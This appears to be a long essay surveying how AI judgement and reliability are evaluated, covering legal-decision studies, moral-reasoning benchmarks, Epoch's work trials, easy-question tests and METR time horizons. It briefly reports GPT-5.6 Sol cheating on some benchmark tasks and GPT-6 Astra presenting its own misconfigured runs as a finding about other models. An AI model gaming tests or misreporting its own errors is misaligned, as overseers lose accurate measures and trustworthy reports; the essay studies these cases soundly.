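The premium example works only because it assumes a right answer. Three experienced doctors might give the intensive-care bed to three different patients. One may have made a mistake, or they may hold different but defensible views about how much promises and years of life should count. A grader who marks an AI system against one doctor's choice measures how well the system agrees with that doctor.

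One way around this is to use the experts' average. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence and uses the judges' average as a conservative benchmark. Every model deviated less from that average than the judges did. The study infers that models that beat this benchmark are closer to any plausible correct sentence, but that doesn't follow if the judges share a bias.

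Suppose the right sentence is 24 months, the judges average 36, and their noise is 10 months. A model that recommends 41 months is only five months from the average, but its squared error is 17² = 289, while the judges' average squared error is 12² + 10² = 244. If b is the judges' bias, σ their noise and d the model's distance from their average, positive in the direction of the bias, the model has the smaller error only when d² + 2bd is less than σ². Closeness to the average is therefore good evidence that a model is consistent with ordinary practice, but it is evidence of accuracy only where ordinary practice is roughly right.

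Graders can instead ask experts which answers they prefer. University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which 16 American law professors wrote 40 representative questions for contract-law courses. They then rated answers without knowing whether colleagues or AI had written them, and they rated the AI answers higher. Contract law suits this kind of test because it often has no single right answer. But the task was to tutor students in short written answers, and a person can explain both sides of a dispute well and still be bad at deciding it.

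When no outcome can show whether a judgement was right, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend evaluating the process that produced it. *MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu and colleagues, applies the same idea to moral reasoning. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios. In some, a model advises a person, and in others it must act by itself. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria, about 23 per scenario, for what good reasoning should include or avoid. The criteria cover whether the model identifies the moral considerations, weighs the trade-offs and gives a recommendation someone could act on.

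Scores on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks did not predict how well models did on *MoReBench*, and neither did the usual relation between a model's size and its performance. This counts against the hope that moral reasoning will come automatically with general capability. It is much weaker evidence on whether elementary mistakes hinder moral reasoning, because benchmarks of advanced mathematics do not measure such mistakes. Models also leaned towards particular moral theories, including Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. A model with such a leaning could give very consistent recommendations about the bed, yet many thoughtful doctors would reject them.

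*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) disputes the low opinion of models that the benchmark encouraged. It divides moral reasoning into four abilities, including identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations and weighing those considerations. It reports that models match or exceed human experts at identifying the facts and weighing the considerations. Even some smaller models performed well on all four abilities when the researchers used better methods to draw out their reasoning. The two papers may be less opposed than they look, because judgement can itself be more or less reliable. A model that weighs considerations well under good conditions has the capability, and a lower score under other conditions shows that it doesn't use that capability dependably.

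Even with better prompting, a checklist can give a long answer that mentions everything a higher score than one from an experienced doctor, who sees at once that two considerations decide the case and may mention only those. It can also give credit to an agent that lists every claim the three patients have and then recommends the wrong patient.

The reasons a system gives may also differ from what produced its decision. Eric Posner, a law professor who has tested AI models as judges, raised this problem in a lecture described by the University of Chicago Law School. He sees a similar gap between how human judges justify their decisions and how they reach them. Models learn from the published justifications, so a grader who rewards good reasons may be rewarding skill at writing them.

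### Changing one feature of a case

Graders can test stated reasons by altering the case. If the hospital's promise is the deciding reason in the bed agent's explanation, graders can delete the promise and see whether the recommendation changes. They can also list the patients in a different order, which should change nothing, or swap two patients' chances of survival, which often should change the recommendation. Graders need both kinds of change because a program that always picks the youngest patient will give the same answer when the list is reordered, as it should, but also when the chances of survival are swapped.

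Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, used this method to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with human judges. They repeated an experiment in which other researchers had asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Across four versions of the case, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The same had been true of law students, while the professional judges had been influenced more by sympathy than by precedent. None of the instructions Posner and Saran tried made the model decide more like the judges.

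By the official standards of law, GPT-4o did better than the judges, because it responded to the legally relevant feature and ignored the irrelevant one. A *Washington Post* commentary, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the result shows either the fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom. We can't tell which from the experiment, because that depends on whether sympathy ought to move a judge in such a case. The experiment was also small, with 31 judges and four versions, or only about eight judges per version.

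In his 2026 lecture, Posner reported another experiment, in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules without a mistake. This is excellent reliability on a legal task, but Posner thinks it may also be a weakness. Law students apply the law just as rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want students as judges.

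Aristotle gives the best reason to share Posner's worry. In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that laws have to be general, so they sometimes go wrong in particular cases, and a fair-minded judge should then correct them. Neither of Posner's experiments shows that AI models lack this ability. A defendant's likeable character does not reveal a flaw in the law, so a model can ignore it and still judge well. A better test would use cases in which following a rule literally defeats its purpose, such as an ambulance entering a park where a by-law bans vehicles. Nearly everyone would agree that a model that fined the driver had judged badly.

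Tests that alter one feature are therefore better at exposing bad judgement than at confirming good judgement. Everyone agrees that the order of the list should not matter, but doctors disagree about how much a patient's age should matter, so graders have no agreed response on age to compare with the agent's.

### Judgement in ordinary work

An organisation can avoid some of this disagreement by testing AI on work for which it already has a standard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, did this with its own tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the same criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, and a score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

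The leading models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a task with this score still counts as failed, because a manager would have rejected or revised the work every time. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a human designer drew a simple one. Fable 5.1 was already good enough at basic charts that Epoch had removed that task from the test and partly automated it.

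GPT-6 Astra made both an elementary slip and an error of judgement in a pilot experiment it ran for Epoch. Astra had to evaluate other models, and it set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher might make the same slip, but would probably wonder why so many answers were missing. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, Astra failed to monitor its own outcomes.

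Epoch published a second round in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's leading model gained 17 points in under a month and OpenAI's gained none.

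The gap between two models with similar benchmark results suggests that the trial measures something the benchmarks miss. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi gives a similar impression of GPT-6.2 Astra, which he  says solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. This is only one person's view, and Epoch's trial covers a small number of tasks at one organisation with its own tastes. The models may also have lost some points through plain errors or a poor grasp of house style. The trial shows that current models fall short on work that calls for judgement, but it does not show how much of the shortfall is due to judgement.

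Hong's results on research tasks come closer to isolating judgement. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. No automatic check can pick the best of several research plans, so somebody has to compare them, and a model that overrates its own work is badly suited to doing that.

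## Whether hard abilities depend on easy ones

GPT-6 Astra's experiment for Epoch went wrong twice, first because of a careless setting and then because the model mistook the missing answers for a discovery. Many people would expect the two mistakes to go together. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) gives a popular version of this idea, that nobody is likely to trust a model with complicated problems if it is unreliable on simple ones. But whether hard abilities depend on easy ones is a question about what a system can do, and people can distrust a system that would decide well.

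### The argument and its defenders

The argument that hard abilities depend on easy ones has two premises. The first is that complex decisions require simple abilities. To choose a patient for the intensive-care bed, an agent has to read charts, compare percentages, keep three people's details apart and remember what the hospital promised. The second is that a complex ability is no better than the simple ones it uses, so an agent that does any of these things badly will also choose badly. If both premises are true, an agent's simple abilities must be sound before it can make complex decisions well.

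The first premise is true, but people often apply it to the wrong abilities. The bed decision involves comparing percentages, not naming the colours of letters in a neon sign, which is basic only in the sense that people find it easy. The second premise is true of only some wholes, because a bad part spoils the whole only when nothing catches or offsets its mistakes. For example, the average quote from four underwriters whose errors are independent is better than a typical single quote, because their mistakes partly cancel.

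The idea that basics come first is much older than computers. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle puts practice before understanding. He argues in Book II that people become builders by building and become just by doing just things, and that people who practise building badly become bad builders. In Book I, he says that students need good habits before they can benefit from lectures on ethics, because they have to know that certain acts are right before they can learn why.

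This supports the dependence claim less than it seems to. The habits Aristotle meant are mostly habits of feeling and desire, such as fearing the right things to the right degree, and misreading a sign is a different kind of failing. He also held, in Book VI, that nobody can be fully good without practical wisdom, or practically wise without being good, so neither can be complete before the other. On his account, learners need a lot of practice before they have good judgement, but they don't have to stop making mistakes first.

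The roboticist Rodney Brooks recommended a similar order for machines in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). Many AI researchers at the time worked on planning and logic in simplified worlds and left perception for later. Brooks built robots in layers instead. The lowest layer of one robot only kept it from bumping into things. Once that worked in a real room, he added a layer that made the robot wander, and then one that made it head for distant places. The lower layers kept running underneath, so he had a complete working robot at every stage.

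Brooks defended this order by citing the pace of evolution. Life took more than three billion years to get from single cells to mammals, while writing and expert knowledge appeared only in the last few thousand years. He inferred that moving about and reacting to the world are the hard part, and that language and reason are fairly simple for a creature that can already do both.

In *Rebooting AI* (2019), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis describe a "robustness gap", in which people see a system work some of the time and assume that a bit more engineering will make it work all of the time. Marcus and Davis doubt this, because they think the dominant methods don't give systems a commonsense grasp of time, space and causation. For their 2020 article *GPT-3, Bloviator*, they asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to continue short stories. When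 one story described a thirsty person with a cold who had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, the model continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die.

Marcus and Davis expected defenders of the model to reply that it gets such stories right when they are worded differently, so it must have the knowledge. They answered that nobody can tell beforehand which wording will work, and that the model's problem is with meaning, not grammar. I think this is the best argument for the dependence claim, because it holds even if the slips are harmless. A slip may be a symptom of missing understanding, and a model that treats grape juice as poisonous may lack the same understanding when it has to choose between patients.

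### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers can reach adult level at draughts and intelligence tests fairly easily, yet struggle to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that it arises because evolution has been refining perception and movement for about a billion years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Seeing feels easy to us because our brains do so much of the work without our noticing.

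Moravec's explanation resembles Brooks's timetable, but the paradox counts against the claim that hard abilities depend on easy ones. If good reasoning required good perception, no system could reason well and see badly, yet some leading models do. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six of them 85 questions from 17 visual tasks, such as counting the loops in a tangle. GPT-5.5 did best, with nine correct answers. Claude Fable 5 got three, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Three people who took the same test averaged 96.1 per cent. On the loop-counting task, all three answered every question correctly, while none of the models answered any correctly.

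Moravec thought that human reasoning works only because a much older, mostly unconscious knowledge of the physical world supports it. A defender of Brooks could say that language models get this support from the text they learned from, since people who can see and move wrote it. That may well be true, but it would mean that a system can acquire the hard ability from people's experience without first having the easy one itself, which contradicts the dependence claim.

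Tests of physical skill can make it hard to tell a missing ability from an unreliable one. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) has 1,156 tasks for AI agents, and nearly all of its results come from simulation. Each agent tried each test only once, so a failure may mean the agent lacks the ability or just had an unlucky run. Of the tasks, 392 have no reference solution to show that an agent could succeed in every setting.

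### How reliably models answer easy questions

Google DeepMind's test of elementary questions, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), separates the two possibilities much better because it repeats every question. The researchers started from social media posts of leading models making silly mistakes, sorted such mistakes into 23 narrow abilities, and wrote new questions for each. A question qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. It also had to be simple to explain and answerable without special knowledge, and a failure had to look absurd in such a capable system.

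The final test has 544 questions covering 20 abilities. They form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without web search or the ability to run code. For the strictest score, a model gets credit for a family only if 16 answers, four to each question, are all correct.

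GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 per cent of families. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 80.5 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7 per cent, and the weakest model got 18.6 per cent. When one success was enough, the five leading models, including Astra, all scored 100 per cent, and the weakest scored about 99 per cent. So Astra is capable of answering every family in the test, and its remaining problem here is reliability.

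Astra, the best model, scored 92.4 per cent, which means that it failed about one family of easy questions in thirteen. Rojas takes the score to mean that it fails about one easy question in thirteen on repeated tries, but a single wrong answer out of 16 is enough to fail a family. If Astra's errors were independent and it had the same chance p of success on every attempt, it would pass a fraction p^16 of the families. Setting p^16 to 0.924 gives a p of about 0.995, or one wrong answer in 200.

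But the errors aren't independent. Faisal reports that Astra gets 97.8 per cent of the questions right on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would win only about 70 per cent of families (0.978^16). It wins 92.4 per cent because its errors cluster on the questions that are harder for it, which it is more likely to get wrong repeatedly. If all its errors fell in the 7.6 per cent of families that it loses, or about ten families, it would fail roughly 29 per cent of attempts in those (2.2/7.6) and none in the rest.

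Astra is therefore much more like agent A, which always fails the same tasks, than agent B, which might fail any task on any day. Clustered errors are better for users who can learn where they occur, but they are harder to remove by asking again and taking the most common answer, because the model may get the same question wrong on most attempts.

The clustering also weakens the argument from Marcus and Davis, at least for this test. If Astra's success depended on lucky wording, it would not get every variant right, four times each, in more than nine out of ten families. However, three variants are too few to rule out that Astra would fail a fourth, and the objection is stronger for models that score much lower.

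People make mistakes on these questions too. At least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, below Astra's 97.8 per cent. If an occasional mistake on an easy question showed that someone couldn't have good judgement, the raters would have a weaker claim to it than Astra. The raters' average can't be compared with Astra's 92.4 per cent, which required 16 correct answers in a row.

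The team built the test around questions that models had failed, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower. The five models they used to select questions were also older than Astra. Google reports that leading models made significant progress on the test over six months. For the five selection models, part of any gain could come from chance, because a model that usually answers a question correctly may have failed it once during selection and will probably do better on another try.

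### The proofs of November 2026

The day before Google released its test, OpenAI and Anthropic published their proofs of VP ≠ VNP. The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 table, each calculation written out in full has more than six billion terms, as NDTV explains. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant, but in 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable one, even though the two differ only in some plus and minus signs. The proofs show that no method based on additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

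AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, and on the 24th OpenAI published nine more mathematical papers. According to Root.cz, one of them settles a question, open since 1969, about the fastest possible way to multiply large tables of numbers.

If the dependence claim covered every hard ability, these proofs would be a very strong counterexample. However, a counterexample needs the ability and the failure to be in the same system, and Anthropic's proof came from an internal research model that might answer every elementary question perfectly. Claude Fable 5 provides a less spectacular case, since it was strong at reasoning and coding when it got only three of the 85 visual questions right. I don't see why advanced mathematics would need perfect vision when advanced coding doesn't.

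### What the easy questions have to do with judgement

To apply a counterexample from mathematics to the bed decision, we also need to know whether the elementary failures involve abilities that judgement uses. Most of them probably don't. Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Faisal divides these errors further. Models misjudged positions, directions or paths in 31 per cent of all the wrong answers and miscounted objects in another 23 per cent. These shares partly reflect how many of the questions include an image, but they still show that the low scores come mainly from visual errors.

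People can have poor vision and excellent judgement. David Tatel, who is blind, served on a US federal appeals court for nearly thirty years. He couldn't have read the neon sign, but nobody would take that as evidence about his ability to decide a case. One important difference from the models is that he knew what he couldn't see and had other people read to him. When a model misreads a chart and reports the result with confidence, people have no reason to think it needs help.

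The effect of longer reasoning also suggests that the elementary failures have different causes. When Kelly and colleagues let models reason longer before answering, scores rose far less on visual perception tasks than on tasks with text and symbols. Many of the text and symbol errors seem to come from answering too quickly, so a user can remove them by allowing more time. The visual errors may occur when the model first turns the image into something it can reason about, and thinking longer about a wrong description doesn't correct it. If one general lack of understanding caused both kinds of error, I would expect extra reasoning to reduce them more equally.

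The test barely covers the abilities closest to judgement. Only two of its 136 families concern cause and effect or hypothetical situations, and only four concern common sense about the physical world. The team's search for structural analogies, in which a model has to see that two situations share a pattern, contributed no families to the final test. This may be because the models rarely failed such questions, and only questions that produced a failure could qualify, or because simple questions about causes and analogies are harder to write.

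Epoch's trial compares the two abilities more directly. Astra is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Google's test, but Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead of Astra on Epoch's own work, which needs more judgement. If unreliability on easy questions were the main limit on judgement, Astra should have done better. The comparison covers only two models, and neither met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, so it doesn't show that a system with many basic failures can have good judgement. But it does make it look less likely that systems gain all abilities in a single order.

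### Errors that a checker can remove

Someone who still believes the dependence claim can reasonably reply that a model can make any number of elementary mistakes while working on a proof, because a computer catches them before they reach the reader. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, and three independently written programs have accepted Anthropic's. The checker rejects each faulty attempt and the model can try again, but nothing comparable can reject a bad choice of patient.

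Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 100. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is about 99.3 per cent (1 − 0.99^500), and a proof checker will identify it. Without a checker, the user has to pick an attempt at random and will be right 1 per cent of the time.

An imperfect reviewer helps much less. Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct answer but also accepts 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If only 1 in 100 answers is correct, the reviewer will accept about five wrong answers for every correct one. For the bed decision, the reviewer would be a doctor or another model, and the review would require judgement. The reviewer might also share the agent's mistakes. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that a model reviewing itself would often approve the wrong answer.

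So success at proofs is weak evidence that a model would do well where it gets one attempt and nobody can check the result. I think the reply is right about this, and it is the main reason not to infer good judgement from the events of November.

Using a checker still doesn't show that hard abilities depend on easy ones, because a checker can only choose among the attempts that a model produces. Retrying would not get a 70-page proof out of a system with no mathematical ability. A system that makes mistakes along the way must therefore already have that ability, and the checker makes its results dependable.

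The basic parts of a decision, such as a blood value, are usually the parts that somebody can check. A nurse can stop most of the agent's misreadings from doing harm if it weighs the patients' claims well, but a perfect score at reading neon signs won't help if it weighs them badly. The lack of a checker for the weighing is therefore a reason to test it directly.

Even in mathematics, a checker leaves some questions to judgement. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but someone still has to decide whether that statement means the same as the conjecture mathematicians care about. To decide this, a reader can concentrate on the definitions and the final statement without following all 70 pages.

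### Where a basic failure does spoil a decision

Some hard abilities depend on particular easy ones. A decision depends on an easy ability when it uses the results of that ability and nothing else supplies or corrects them. If a hospital's bed agent works alone from scanned notes and misreads a kidney value, it may give the bed to a patient who can't benefit, however well it weighs the patients' claims. In that hospital, the visual failures on Google's test are a serious warning. They matter much less in a hospital where the agent receives typed records that a nurse has verified, even if both hospitals use the same model.

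Other basic failures are harder to work around because they can affect how a model weighs considerations. Thirteen of the 136 families on Google's test require a model to follow a strict instruction that goes against what it would naturally write. A hospital might tell its agent to ignore which patient has the best insurance. An agent that breaks simple instructions of this kind could let insurance influence its choice, even with verified records.

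Kelly and colleagues also began with mistakes on questions that contain a false assumption. Suppose a doctor asks which of three patients should get the only free bed, when the records show that a second bed became free an hour ago. An agent that accepts the doctor's assumption will compare the patients carefully and turn away two of them, although the hospital has a bed for one of those two.

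## Whether small errors rule out long and complex decisions

A hospital agent working from verified records can still make bad decisions if each decision takes enough steps. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p, success at one step doesn't affect the next, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The agent then gets all n steps right with probability p^n. At 99 per cent per step, it gets 10 steps right about 90 per cent of the time, 100 steps 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. To have an even chance of getting 1,000 steps right, it needs a p of 0.5^(1/1000), or about 99.93 per cent, which is an average of one error in roughly 1,400 steps.

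The accumulation claim applies this arithmetic to complex decisions. It assumes that such decisions take many steps, that every step has to be right, that nobody corrects a wrong step, and that errors are independent. The last assumption greatly affects the result. Suppose an agent makes no errors in nine runs out of ten and gets 10 per cent of its steps wrong in the tenth. Its average accuracy is still 99 per cent per step, but it completes 100 steps without error about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent if errors were independent.

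### Time horizons and half-lives

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures their length in human working time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. The same curve gives an 80 per cent horizon. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works, since it usually finishes several times faster than a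 person.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's early results. In his model, an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the time a human would need for the task, however much it has already completed. Its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and its 50 per cent horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

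If the 50 per cent horizon is T, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T), which is the p^n formula with human minutes in place of steps. The horizon for a success rate p is T × ln p / ln 0.5, so the 80 per cent horizon is 0.32T and the 99 per cent horizon is only 0.014T. Ord took the formula's good fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

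His prediction was close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data. METR first estimated the model's horizons at 59 minutes for 50 per cent success and 15 minutes for 80 per cent, a ratio of 0.25. By March 2026, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR's estimates were about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36.

The prediction was much worse for Claude Opus 4.6. In a note on its own statistical assumptions, METR (2026) put Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, from which Ord's model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of nearly four hours. METR's curve implied only a little over one hour. If a 12-hour task were eleven tasks of that shorter length in a row, Opus 4.6 would complete it about 9 per cent of the time (0.8^11), but METR's estimate was 50 per cent. Opus 4.6 did far better on long tasks than we would expect from its record on short ones, which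 is the opposite of what the accumulation claim implies.

Part of this result comes from METR's choice of curve, which is strongly affected by occasional failures on very easy tasks. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, the 50 per cent horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80 per cent horizon rose to over 2 hours, which brought the ratio between them much closer to Ord's. The measurement is also very noisy. METR's confidence interval for the model's 50 per cent horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

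The horizons of stronger models are even harder to estimate. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on the set of tasks it used for Claude Mythos Preview in May, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of those 228 tasks take people that long. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours. That would be a quarter of a 16-hour horizon, fairly near Ord's prediction, but the 16-hour figure is too uncertain for the ratio to mean much. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and Metavert lists its 50 per cent horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if it is left out, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers none of these three figures robust.

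### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption that the risk of failure is constant, after reading an analysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which the success rate on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k). λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and k sets how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. In Hamilton's fits, k was about 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for people.

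For a model with a 12-hour half-life, the two curves give very different horizons at high success rates:

| Required success rate | Horizon if the risk is constant | Horizon if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

Ord adds that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull but predicts a 99 per cent horizon twenty times as long. He concludes that nobody really knows how long a task these models can complete with 99 per cent reliability.

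The risk may also only appear to fall. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length carry a 1 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10 per cent. The average risk starts at 5.5 per cent a minute. After 30 minutes, nearly all the runs that haven't failed are on the safer tasks, so the average has dropped to about 1.5 per cent, although no task has become safer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's are not enough to distinguish such a mixture from a risk that really falls, or even from one that rises.

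Repeated runs can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If each task's risk is constant, two runs of a one-hour task will both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does, because both involve two hours at the same risk. This holds even if some tasks are riskier than others. If the risk falls as a task goes on, the second hour is safer than the first, so the two-hour run succeeds more often than the pair, and if the risk rises, it succeeds less often.

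Zhao found no evidence of falling risk in METR's data. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, the comparison pointed to rising risk. The results from the later release were less clear and depended on how METR had obtained the human times. In an analysis that Zhao cites, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that the 50 per cent horizon shrank by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4 when four runs in a row had to succeed. A constant risk would shrink it by a factor of four.

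Errors that cause further errors would produce this pattern, but so would tasks whose difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need for them. There is independent evidence that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily beyond that. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

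### How quickly high reliability could follow

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that we can't learn anything about reliable performance from a graph of 50 per cent success. He is right that a hospital couldn't use an agent that fails half the time. But a model's half-life can grow only if the model makes some kind of error less often, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

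On Ord's constant-risk model, the 50 per cent horizon has to double about six times before the 99 per cent horizon reaches the 50 per cent horizon's original length. That takes about three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time in METR's first paper, or about two years at the four months given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If k stays at 0.6, it takes about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years even at the faster pace.

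The doubling time is the most robust number in these calculations. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The trend may not hold for ordinary work. Naam estimates from company data that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark scores would lead him to expect horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. People who know a project well can finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, so some of the gap comes from whose time is used to measure the task. That still leaves a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes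 to the messiness of real work.

### What happens after the first mistake

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests how errors build up by changing only the length of a task, not its kind. It gives models all the knowledge they need and a complete plan, so that they only have to carry out the plan. Models that could do the simple version still failed when it became longer. The paper concludes that these were failures of execution, not of reasoning.

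They also point out that a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. With an even chance of success, an agent that is 99 per cent accurate can do 69 steps, one that is 99.5 per cent accurate can do 138, and one that is 99.9 per cent accurate can do 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point from the first agent to the last, even though the last can do tasks ten times as long. However, Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold cut in errors to be as hard as the last.

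Sinha and colleagues found that models become more likely to make a mistake when the text they are given contains their own earlier mistakes. They call this self-conditioning, and it affected larger models too. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect. *The Ineliminable Anchor* adds that the accuracy of Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, stayed relatively stable up to the hundredth turn when it reasoned first.

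Self-conditioning means that errors are not independent, but it doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first mistake. Suppose an agent's error rate is 1 per cent per step and jumps to 5 per cent once it has made an error. It still completes 100 steps without a mistake 37 per cent of the time, but it averages about 2.5 errors per run, compared with one if the rate had stayed at 1 per cent. The effect therefore matters most when a task can still succeed after a few mistakes, or when somebody corrects them along the way. It is also a reason for the hospital to delete a misread value from the agent's notes rather than just add the right one underneath.

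*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on AI agent failures and found a similar pattern. Failures compounded nonlinearly as tasks got longer, and success on the parts of a task did not reliably lead to success on the whole. Both findings fit self-conditioning, but also independent errors, since p^n is already nonlinear in n.

### Checking and voting

Engineers make long processes work with imperfect parts by catching errors. If an agent gets 1 per cent of its steps wrong and a check repairs 90 per cent of those errors, the remaining error rate is 0.1 per cent. The agent then completes 100 steps with no uncorrected errors about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent without the check. Over 1,000 steps, its success rate falls to about 37 per cent, and the check would have to repair 99 per cent of errors to bring it back to 90 per cent.

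This assumes that the check never damages a correct step, but *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that asking a model to reconsider can spoil right answers. If the check repairs 90 per cent of errors but also spoils 1 per cent of correct steps, the error rate rises to about 1.1 per cent, and the agent completes 100 steps only 33 per cent of the time. Because correct steps are so much more common than errors, this check helps only if it spoils fewer than about one correct step in 110. This may partly explain why Albayaydh and colleagues found that adding more software around a model doesn't consistently make it more reliable.

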